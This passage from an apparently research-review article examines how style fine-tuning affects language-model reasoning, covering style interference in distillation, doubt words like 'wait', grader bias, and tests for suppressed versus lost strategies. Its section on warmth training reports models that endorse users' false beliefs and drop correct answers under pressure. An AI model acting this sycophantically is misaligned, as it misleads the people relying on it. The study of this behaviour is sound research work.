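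The proofs also make it hard to extend Yue and colleagues' conclusion to the newest models. A base model would be very unlikely to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 1,024 attempts. But the newest models may also differ from the ones Yue and colleagues tested in size, pre-training and working time, so the proofs don't show that reinforcement learning supplied the missing ability.

A list of successes also can't show that nothing was lost. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of them. Most of those may be too hard, but without a comparable model that had no style training, nobody can tell whether a model with a different style would have solved a few more. The successes are also consistent with the claim that the assistant style makes reasoning take more tokens. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly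 1 to 20 million tokens, and even if the style doubled the number needed, the model could still have found every one of these proofs.

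## Side effects of training on a new style

A model may reason worse after training on a new style even though the style can express every inference it needs. Learning unfamiliar wording changes weights that the model also uses to solve problems, so the training can accidentally damage a skill, which is called interference. The model may also learn an attitude along with the style, such as a reluctance to contradict the user, and this could make its reasoning worse too.

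The Classical Chinese experiment showed signs of interference, because every fine-tuned model lost accuracy when it had room to finish its answer, including one that had not changed register. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent interference in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* by controlling which model wrote which words of the training examples.

### The teacher's steps in the student's phrases

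Huang and colleagues wanted Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, to learn programming from GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. They first used the standard method of fine-tuning the smaller model on the larger model's solutions. After training on 80,000 examples, the smaller model's scores fell on two sets of programming problems, from 55.1% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench-V5 and from 18.8% to 8.7% on OJBench.

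They blamed the teacher's style. Because fine-tuning teaches wording and steps together, they split the training loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the examples, into two parts:

loss = loss on capability tokens + loss on style tokens

Capability tokens, such as code and numbers, carry the solution. Style tokens, such as "wait" and "but", express tone or link one thought to the next.

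Training raises the score of each token in an example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the student model already gives that token. Suppose the student gives the right number a probability of 90%, but nearly always starts with "Okay" and gives the teacher's "We" a probability of 0.1%. The increase is then proportional to 0.1 for the number and 0.999 for "We", about ten times as large. Because the same weights help produce both tokens, many large increases for connecting words could disturb the calculations.

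In the alternative method, TESSY, the two models take turns writing each example. The student starts, writing up to 20 tokens at a time. A small model trained to recognise style tokens cuts the text where those tokens end, and the teacher continues from there. When the teacher's text turns from the solution to connecting phrases, another small model cuts it and the student takes over. Once the reasoning is finished, the student writes the final answer alone. The teacher wrote about 78% of the tokens. Training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's scores to 62.9% on LiveCodeBench-V5 and 25.4% on OJBench.

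Huang and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the work. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after each kind of training, including on a third test, LiveCodeBench-Pro.

| Who wrote the working | Who wrote the answer | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | No further training | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Student | Teacher | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 |
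| Teacher | Student | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| Both, alternating | Teacher | 24.4 | 11.9 |
| Both, alternating | Student | 36.7 | 25.4 |

Having the teacher and student alternate in writing the working helped only if the student also wrote the answer. Most of the reasoning comes before the answer, so the teacher's answers probably did harm through their wording and layout. This is some of the best evidence for interference from style. But the harm may instead have come from the teacher correcting the student's mistakes when writing the answer, since training on such examples would teach a model that its answer need not follow from its working.

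### Losses that unfamiliar wording doesn't explain

Training a model on its own words can still lower its programming scores, so unfamiliar wording is not the whole problem. Huang and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the teacher's answer and had it write a solution in its own words. Training on those solutions lowered its score to 14.2% on OJBench and 19.3% on LiveCodeBench-Pro. Training on the teacher's own solutions did less harm on both benchmarks. When Qwen3-8B instead wrote five solutions to each question and the teacher chose the best one, training on the chosen solutions barely changed its scores.

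Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, suggest that self-distillation can degrade reasoning because a model that has seen the solution doesn't need to express doubt or look for errors. On 100 mathematics problems, a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote about 13,000 tokens per response on its own and 1,900 with the full solution in its prompt. Its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from about 14 per 1,000 tokens to 5.

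They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct responses it had written unaided or 800 it had written with the solution in view. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided responses, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The model wrote both sets, so another model's style can't explain the difference. The aided responses taught it to write as if it already knew the answer. They were also much shorter, so the drop could come from missing steps as well as missing expressions of doubt.

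Training on GPT-OSS's solutions also hurt Qwen3-8B's programming more than its mathematics. Its AIME 2024 score went from 76.7% to 76.9%, and its AIME 2025 score fell by less than 3 points. If the training had damaged reasoning in general, mathematics should have suffered about as much as programming. The interference may have mainly affected weights that the model uses for programming, or the model may have adopted the teacher's habits only on the kind of question it had trained on.

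Other student models improved with the same teacher. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters rose from 5.8% to 11.4% on OJBench after training on GPT-OSS's solutions alone. The base version of Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B also improved. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B had more performance to lose because it had already received more thorough post-training.

A simple measure of style also fails to predict the damage. The words in DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-OSS's solutions were about equally similar to those in Qwen3-8B's, scoring 0.846 and 0.849 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet TESSY's advantage over the teacher's own solutions was about 3 points with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and about 17 with GPT-OSS.

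Length may account for part of TESSY's advantage. Its examples were on average about 7,600 tokens shorter than GPT-OSS's solutions, and a student that learns to write long solutions is more likely to reach the 40,000-token limit used in testing. The limit made a large difference to GPT-OSS, the teacher. On OJBench, solutions that the teacher and student wrote together scored 11 percentage points higher than GPT-OSS's own when both methods had 40,000 tokens, but GPT-OSS scored slightly higher when it had 64,000.

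Part of the loss was also easy to avoid. Huang and colleagues added a distinctive system prompt (an instruction placed before the question) to the teacher's examples and used the same prompt in testing. This reduced the loss from 10.0 points to 4.7 on OJBench and from 3.3 to 0.7 on LiveCodeBench-Pro.

### Whether "wait" is only style

How to interpret TESSY depends on which words count as style. Huang and colleagues trained the small models that cut the text on examples in which GPT-OSS had marked "transitional, filler, or tone-setting phrases", including expressions of hesitation. Such phrases can determine what comes next, as the opening "Okay" did. In one illustration, the student writes "Alternatively, here's an idea", so the teacher has to supply another approach. The student also usually determined when the reasoning stopped. TESSY may therefore have preserved Qwen3-8B's habits of checking,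 changing approach and stopping, as well as its tone.

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues tested whether expressions of doubt affect reasoning. They took failed attempts at mathematics problems by two Qwen3 base models, cut each attempt off partway and let the model continue. In some cases they first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which gave no hint of where the mistake was. With such a phrase, around 15% of the failed attempts went on to reach the correct answer. Almost none did when the model continued without one after 90% of the attempt had been written.

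Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five models on 800 of the models' own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. All five did worse on AIME 2024. The largest, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters, fell from 24 of the 30 problems (80.0%) to 13 (43.3%). The instruction probably removed checks along with the words that introduce them. When the researchers instead blocked nine doubt words while two models were writing, accuracy fell by only around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed doubt in other words. This suggests that the checking matters more than the particular words used.

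Many of these expressions don't help the reasoning. In four reasoning models, when a doubt arose without a visible error, the reasoning it questioned was already correct about three-quarters of the time. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) compares Olmo 3's solutions to one problem before and after reinforcement learning. The base model used "wait" 10 times, to question its results. The trained model used it 36 times in a response about a quarter longer, sometimes only to introduce a restatement, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

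The same word can be useful early in a solution and wasteful later. According to *Oops, Wait* (2026), uses before the model settles on an answer tend to reconsider or extend the reasoning, and later uses tend to recheck it. In a solution examined in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), two early uses led to helpful corrections, while a late one reopened a settled question and wasted about 700 tokens.

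"Wait" may also reflect a change in reasoning that began before the model wrote the word. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) identifies features inside a model that are active just before the word and influence whether the model starts again, recalls something or double-checks. Deleting "wait" from training data could therefore remove only the visible sign of the change, or the change as well.

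No fixed list of words can separate style from reasoning, because the same word can be either one depending on where it appears. A better test is to remove or replace the word in a particular place and see whether the next steps change. For example, "wait" is part of the reasoning if the model skips a check without it, and only style if the model makes the same check anyway. By this test, some of TESSY's style tokens were almost certainly capability tokens.

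Interference can still matter. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same 800 solutions, which used "wait" an average of 77 times each. Some models' AIME 2024 scores rose to as much as 2.6 times the original, while other models got worse. The models that got worse had assigned very low probabilities to "wait" and "alternatively" before training. This fits Huang and colleagues' explanation, though the models also differed in other ways. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that large differences between a teacher's and a student's predictions were much more common on connecting words than on numbers and mathematical symbols. Some of those connecting words redirect the reasoning, so reducing the differences could change more than style.

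### Training models to sound warm

Neutral-looking words can also reflect a model's attitude. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B used as teachers, one tolerant of harm and one averse to it. They diverged on only about 2% of tokens. For the harm-averse teacher, these tokens were concentrated among function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "but"). A filter that checks only for explicit moral language could miss much of this difference.

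Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the best-known experiment on tone and accuracy, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April). They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

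The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions and averaged 7.4. The abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points. In the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026), a warm model asked about coughing to prevent a heart attack calls it "an interesting response", whereas most models identify the idea as a hoax.

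The researchers then added a personal remark, a false belief or both to each question. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models'.

| What the user added | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.4 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
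| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

To test whether any fine-tuning would have this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same responses in a cold style, which was direct, concise and unemotional, and trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in all conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of them. This is good evidence that the content of the training mattered, but the cold style may have taught directness as well as removing warmth. The comparison is weakest for GPT-4o because its cold version was trained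 at a lower learning rate, so each example changed it less.

The warm models mostly kept their general ability. They did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses were shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Warmth made the models less likely to give a correct answer in conversation, but these results don't suggest that it made them worse at reasoning in general.

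### The missing neutral control

Because a cold style is not neutral, a control with no change of tone was still missing. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added one in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* by training models on the original chatbot responses. They drew nearly ten times as many conversations from the same public collection and tested three small models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

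| Model and test | Original | Trained, tone unchanged | Trained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B, misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |
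| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, medicine | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Across the table, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points when the tone stayed the same and 5.9 points when it became warm. So in these models, fine-tuning on the conversations was enough to cause about as large a loss as Ibrahim and colleagues reported. Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause.

That conclusion is too broad. They tested only models with about 8 billion parameters, whereas the cold versions that kept their accuracy had at least 32 billion. Small models may be easier to damage, as Llama-8b's loss on MMLU also suggests, and training on many more conversations could do more damage. Both results could be correct if the fine-tuning itself causes most of the damage in small models and the warmth causes most of it in larger ones. Training the larger models on the unchanged responses would test this.

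Shi and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment in which users stated false beliefs. They measured agreement on questions of opinion, where the original models already chose the user's view about 94–96% of the time, so warmth couldn't have increased agreement much.

### Tone or a policy of agreeing

In the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim and colleagues gave rewriting instructions that called for contractions and an informal style, but also for reassurance, gentle comfort and validation of the user's feelings. A model can easily learn from examples rewritten this way to support whatever the user says, even if every example is factually correct. In that case, the training has changed when the model disagrees as well as how warmly it writes.

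If so, warmth and agreement should be separable, and some evidence suggests they are. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 open models play agreeable and disagreeable characters. Agreeable characters endorsed users' views much more often in some models, but in others the relationship was absent or reversed. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini different instructions about tone. With the original experiment's warmth instructions, it scored 4.3 out of 5 for empathy in counselling and got 62% of trivia questions right. When told to make emotional connection its highest priority, it scored 4.7 for empathy and got 72% of the trivia right, nearly the same as the 73% it got when told to avoid emotional language. Some of the 10-point difference between the two sets of warm instructions may come from the marking, which required an exact match and could penalise a casually worded answer.

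Another of their experiments shows the policy more clearly, because the models still knew the facts but stood by them less often. They trained the three small models on warm responses to questions similar to those in the tests. This time, accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medicine stayed within 3 points of the original. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, honest responses fell from 50% to 27% in Llama, from 31% to 22% in Qwen and from 68% to 55% in the distilled DeepSeek model.

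When the training responses matched their tone to the task and were firm with users who held mistaken views, honesty was higher than after warm training in all three models, at 42%, 51% and 62%. Those responses taught a different policy as well as a different tone, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which re-examines the evidence on sycophancy, traces the pressure to agree to how developers specify the rubric that a judge uses to score responses during training, rather than to tone.

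Agreeing with users can't explain all of the extra errors. When users expressed no belief or emotion, the error rate of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models was still about 7 percentage points higher than that of the originals. A question about a common misconception may invite agreement with a false premise, but most trivia questions contain nothing to agree with. Interference or a habit of answering casually and with too little care could account for some of those errors.

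## Tests that tell a suppressed reasoning path from a lost one

Since accuracy alone can't show whether a reasoning path has survived training, researchers have to look for the path itself. They can do this with two copies of a model, one saved before style training and one after. A small counting problem makes the possible tests easier to follow. How many whole numbers from 0 to 999 contain at least one 7? The answer is 271, and there are several ways to get it:

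- By number of sevens: 243 numbers contain exactly one 7, 27 contain two, and 1 contains three.
- By complement: 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 of the 1,000 numbers contain no 7, which leaves 271.
- By first seven: write every number with three digits, so that 7 becomes 007. The first 7 is in the hundreds place in 100 numbers, the tens place in 90 and the units place in 81.

### Sorting correct solutions by strategy

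The simplest test is to sample many solutions to the problem from both models, keep the correct ones, and sort them by strategy, ignoring the wording. If a strategy still appears after training, even rarely, the strong claim is false for that strategy. If it no longer appears, any of the three claims could still be right.

Researchers should give both models the same total token budget and enough tokens per attempt to finish. They should also report how often the path appears per attempt, because a model that writes more per attempt makes fewer attempts within the budget. Suppose one model writes 500 tokens per attempt and the other 1,000. With 300,000 tokens, the first makes 600 attempts and the second 300, so a path that appears in 1% of each model's attempts turns up about six times in the first sample and three times in the second. The second model produces the path half as often for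 the same number of tokens, even though it is equally likely to produce it in any one attempt.

Identical sampling settings can also favour one model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every version of Olmo 3 at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. Repeating the test at several temperatures guards against this.

Sorting solutions by approach is the hard part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two solutions as different if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of pure geometry. Two people used this definition to judge 80 pairs of correct solutions and agreed on 80% of them. Common automatic measures did badly, because light rewording could make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than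 two with different approaches. Karouzos and colleagues used a measure of this kind on Olmo 3.

A language model, GPT-5.2, sorted more accurately. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 on which the annotators had agreed. Using it, Lee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 1.79 in a 3-billion-parameter model. On a separate test, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 60% to 64%. A model can therefore solve more problems while using fewer reasoning paths. Like the earlier results on reinforcement learning, this is not evidence about style.

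A model with more correct solutions has more chances to show a rare strategy. To make the comparison fair, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) drew eight correct solutions per problem from each of two models, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. It left out the 59 of 500 problems where at least one model had fewer than eight correct solutions, and a lost path might matter most on problems like those. An audit found that about 7% of the correct answers came from unsound reasoning, so researchers should read any solution that is the only example of its strategy.

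Tests should sort wrong attempts too. *Poly-EPO* (2026) instructs its sorter to ignore style and tone, and to keep a solution in its group despite a minor arithmetic error. Without the rule about arithmetic errors, a path that a model still tries but now often gets wrong could look like one it no longer tries.

### What a search that finds nothing can show

The pass@k formula also limits what a failed search can show, because n independent attempts all miss a path of probability p with a chance of (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with finding nothing, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

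(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A path that never appears in 300 attempts could therefore still have a true rate of about 1%.

This limit applies to one problem and one prompt. If researchers spread 300 attempts over 30 problems, the 1% limit applies only to the average rate. The rate on any single problem, with its ten attempts, could be as high as 26%. The limit also rises if the sorter misses solutions that use the path. If it recognises only 80% of them, the limit for 300 attempts becomes 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

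Failing to find a path after training also means little unless the earlier model used it fairly often. If the earlier model used it in 0.5% of attempts, 300 attempts would miss it 22% of the time even if training had changed nothing. A researcher who checks many problems will mistake some paths for lost. If a path has a 1% rate on each of 50 problems, 300 attempts at each will miss it on two or three of them on average.

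### Graders who can see the prose

A grader who reads the solutions may reward the style instead of the reasoning. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked five language models to choose between two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (a notation for headings, bold type and lists). Four of the five strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

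Newer models have some of the same weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how well five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged which of two answers was better. The order of the answers had swayed older judges but hardly affected these models. However, all five too often switched away from the better answer when it contained padding, and an emotional tone swayed them at least as much as it had swayed two models from 2024. Some of these switches may be reasonable, because padding or emotion can make an answer less clear.

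Telling a grader to ignore style may not be enough. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B that instruction in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, but it still scored essays an average of 1.9 points lower out of 10 when they were rewritten in informal language. Informal answers to mathematics and programming questions lost little or nothing. The experiment had only 20 questions per subject, but we would expect this contrast if graders rely more on style when they can't check the content.

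Human votes aren't a neutral standard either. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that French users favoured models that used more formatting, but it couldn't determine whether users liked the formatting itself or whether better models used more of it.

In a test of style training, this bias could make a model's score too high or too low. A grader that favors the assistant style might pass weak solutions from the trained model, hiding a loss. If the grader has trouble following casual solutions, it might miss strategies in the earlier model's work. It may also mark down an unusual strategy because it differs from the expected one. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model graders that took marks off solutions for correctly showing that part of a statement was false, because the question had asked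 for a proof.

Questions with checkable answers avoid most of this, since a final answer such as 271 is correct in any style. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to compare final answers with a reference, and it agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses. Grading whole proofs was less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs from a mathematics olympiad 66% of the marks, while human reviewers gave them 47%, even though the proofs had already been put into a standard format. A program can check every step of a proof written in the formal language Lean, but a model may fail to write one only because it is bad at Lean.

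Intermediate results often reveal the path a solution took, which a correct answer alone doesn't. In the problem about sevens, a program could sort most solutions by looking for 243 and 27, for 729, or for 100, 90 and 81. Where a program can't do this, a model that played no part in training should sort the solutions. Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety, using a language model as the judge. The number of approaches fell by 18% according to that judge and by 38% according to an independent one.

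### Supplying the opening steps

A model that doesn't use a strategy may be unable to carry it out, or may only fail to start on it. To find out which, researchers can give the first steps of a known solution to the model from before assistant training and to the trained model, and have each continue. If the trained model finishes as often as the earlier one, it has kept the later steps, and the strong claim is false for that part of the path. If it fails even when given most of the solution, the strong claim remains possible.

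Lee and colleagues did something similar when choosing their problems. GPT-5.2 wrote four approaches to each problem, a small model tried each one, and they kept problems with at least three distinct approaches that worked. They also found that training a model to look for several approaches helped mainly on problems where it could already carry them out.

An opening such as "First count the numbers with no 7" can give away too much, because it states the whole complement strategy and leaves only arithmetic. Success after that opening doesn't show that the model would have found the strategy without help, so it is better to supply one step, then two, and see where the models start to differ. A model might also not follow the opening and return to its usual method, so the finished solutions need to be sorted by method. Unfamiliar wording could also disrupt the trained model for reasons unrelated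 to the strategy. Testing openings in both styles, and a matching opening for a common strategy, would reveal this.

### Asking for another register

If the default claim is right, asking for the wording that usually came with a reasoning path should bring the path back. Both models should get the same request. If the earlier model is a base model, it may not follow instructions, so worked examples are better. The examples should cover other problems and avoid the missing strategy, or they will teach it.

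If the reasoning path stays rare, the next step is to ask for the strategy by name without changing the style. If the model then uses the path, this shows that the path is still available and that the wording was not what suppressed it. More mistakes or tokens than in the earlier model would favour the claim that training made the path harder to use.

The main danger is that the model does not follow the requested style. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that prompts can steer the style of a model's proofs, but researchers still have to check the style of its reasoning separately. A casual prompt may also encourage shorter or more careless solutions, which could make a reasoning path look less accurate than it is.

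### Retraining on the missing strategy

A model that has kept most of what a strategy requires should relearn the strategy from a few examples faster than a control model that never had it. Faster relearning is evidence that the strategy was suppressed, and the amount of retraining needed is one measure of how hard it is to recover. If the trained model learns no faster than the control, the strategy may be lost.

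A model's ordinary behaviour may not show whether a reasoning path is suppressed or lost. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of the original training relearned the behaviour faster. These results support using relearning speed as a test, but the experiments covered safety, misaligned behaviour and sentiment, not how quickly reasoning strategies return.

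The control for a relearning test is difficult to choose. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) used a randomly initialised network, which was possible because the task was to learn an artificial grammar. After fine-tuning had suppressed some rules, the fine-tuned network relearned most of them much faster than the untrained one learned them, but this advantage disappeared if the fine-tuning had gone on long enough. The easiest rules were an exception, because the untrained network learned them in very few steps while the fine-tuned network first had to undo the suppression. Slow relearning of an easy strategy is therefore weak evidence that the strategy was lost.

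A randomly initialised language model would have to learn English as well as the strategy. One alternative is to train a small model from scratch on text that omits the strategy. Another is to invent a strategy of similar difficulty and measure how quickly the trained model learns it.

Fast recovery can also mislead, because the retraining examples may teach the strategy again. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) reduces this risk in a test of erased knowledge by retraining on related paragraphs that leave out the answers to the test questions. For reasoning, researchers could retrain on related problems solved with other strategies. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports a clearer case of suppression, in which mathematical ability that seemed lost returned after training on format alone.

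### Adding up the wordings

Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can measure paths too rare to find by sampling. As in the tournament example, the probability of a path is a sum, taken here over individual wordings instead of styles:

P(path | problem) = sum over wordings of P(wording | problem)

A test that scores only one wording of a reasoning path can mistake a change in style for a change in how often the model takes that path. Suppose a path has only two wordings, one casual and one formal. Training lowers the probability of the casual wording from 8% to 0.5% and raises that of the formal one from 2% to 9.5%. The path would seem 16 times less likely if the test scored only the casual wording, and almost five times more likely if it scored only the formal one. The two probabilities add up to 10% both before and after training, so the model takes the path as often as before.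 Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting geometric mean falls from 4% to 2.2% even though the total hasn't changed.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Ruan et al., 2025) found that longer fine-tuning made reference solutions less probable while accuracy held steady. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found a related effect, in which replacing one correct form of an answer with the standard form raised models' stated confidence by 11 percentage points.

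Researchers can estimate the sum from a sample, since a real solution has too many possible wordings to list. A helper model Q, such as the tested model with the strategy named in its prompt, writes many solutions. For each solution that uses the path, researchers divide its probability under the tested model by its probability under Q, and they count every other solution as zero. The average over all the solutions is an unbiased estimate of P(path | problem), because dividing by the probability under Q corrects for how often Q writes each version.

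If the sum is unchanged, the model has lost nothing on that problem. If the sum falls under the ordinary prompt but not under a prompt that asks for the path, the result fits the default claim. A fall under both prompts supports the cost claim. The strong claim requires a sum below the chosen threshold under every prompt. The estimate can be poor if Q rarely produces the wordings that the tested model is most likely to produce, because one rare sample may then dominate the average. Using short solutions and several different helpers reduces this problem.

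### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose researchers run these tests on the problem about sevens (all numbers here are invented). With the ordinary prompt, both models answer 270 of 300 attempts correctly, so their accuracy is the same. In its correct solutions, the earlier model counts by number of sevens 150 times, by complement 90 times and by first seven 30 times. The trained model uses these strategies 264, 6 and 0 times. Eight correct solutions drawn at random would contain an average of 2.6 different strategies before training and 1.2 after.

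The table shows how many of 300 attempts reach the correct answer by each of the two strategies that became rarer.

| Prompt | Complement, before | Complement, after | First seven, before | First seven, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| Examples in casual style | 93 | 84 | 33 | 0 |
| Strategy requested by name | 288 | 285 | 276 | 171 |
| Opening step supplied | 291 | 288 | 282 | 216 |

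The results for the complement strategy fit the default claim. Casual examples bring use of the strategy back up to 84, compared with 93 for the earlier model, and the difference has a standard error of about 11. When the prompt asks for the strategy, the two models are almost equally accurate.

The trained model never counted by first seven in 300 attempts, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1%. Adding up the probabilities of the strategy's possible wordings gives an estimate of 0.04%. The model can still use the strategy when asked, which rules out the strong claim. However, it succeeds only 171 times, compared with 276 for the earlier model. After ten steps of retraining on other counting problems, it succeeds 273 times, while a control model that never had the strategy needs 150 steps to do as well. This indicates that the path is suppressed, and the cost claim best describes the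 model before retraining.

The casual examples did not help with this strategy, so its usual wording probably wasn't what limited it. The training examples may have been formal and also contained very few solutions of this kind. The tests can measure how much accuracy the model lost, but they can't separate those two causes, because the same training changed both the style and the mix of strategies.

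## A training experiment that varies style and reasoning separately

To separate the effect of a style from the effect of the strategies that came with it, researchers need training data in which the two vary independently. In the experiment proposed here, which nobody appears to have run, they would train identical copies of one base model on the same problems with the same verified steps, varying only the register of the solutions and the number of strategies shown for each problem. This design avoids the confounding of language with culture that weakened the human experiments.

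Existing experiments supply parts of the design. Li and Zhou varied the register and used terse modern Chinese to control for brevity. Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of solution types per problem, but not the register. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on logic problems with solutions written in ordinary language or in one of three symbolic formats. One symbolic format also left out facts the solution didn't need, so it changed the content as well as the notation.

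### The training sets

Each problem comes from a family with four known strategies. One such family is counting the numbers in a range that contain a given digit. For the problem about sevens, a fourth strategy is to count 100 numbers for each of the three places a 7 can occupy, subtract the 10 numbers with 7s in both places for each pair of places, and add back 1 for the number 777, which gives 300 − 30 + 1 = 271.

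For each family, the training data includes three of the four strategies and leaves out the fourth, chosen at random. The experiment measures this held-out strategy after training. A model could learn the other three afresh from training examples in any register, so the held-out strategy is the one that shows what training did to an ability the base model already had. The base model has to use that strategy in at least 5% or so of its correct solutions, or a loss would be hard to detect.

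Every training set has three solutions to each of 4,000 problems, which makes 12,000 examples. In the several-strategy sets, each of the three solutions uses a different strategy. In the one-strategy sets, all three use the same strategy, chosen at random for each problem, so every set still uses each strategy about equally often. These three solutions are worded differently because repeating one text would reduce the variety in wording as well as in strategy.

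Both kinds of set come in three registers, which makes six sets. Here is the complement strategy in each register.

| Register | Solution |
|---|---|
| Assistant | To find how many numbers contain at least one 7, it is helpful to count those that contain none. Each of the three digits has 9 possible values, giving 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 numbers. Subtracting these from the total of 1,000 leaves 271. |
| Terse technical | No 7: 9 choices per digit, 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. At least one 7: 1,000 − 729 = 271. |
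| Conversational | ok so count the ones with no 7 first. you've got 9 choices for each digit so that's 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and 1,000 − 729 leaves 271 |

Five randomly assigned copies train on each set, and each copy has a different random seed, which determines the order of its examples. Random assignment matters less here than it does with people, because the copies start out identical, but it keeps differences in hardware or software from correlating with register.

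Each of the six sets also comes in two versions. In one, the working is in the assigned register and the final answer is only a number. In the other, the working is a plain list of equations, the same for every register, and only the explanation after it is in the assigned one. In a related test, Li and Zhou trained a model on the Classical Chinese working without training it on the answers. This lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, so training on the answers had contributed little. But both of their models learned the new register in the working, so the result doesn't show how a style used only in the answer would affect accuracy.

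### Changing the wording without changing the steps

The hardest part of the experiment is writing versions of a solution that differ only in wording. Two studies of how language models rewrite people's texts seem to disagree about whether this is possible. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined more than 880,000 texts and reported that when models rewrite texts, they make the styles more uniform but keep the core content. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models change the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar.

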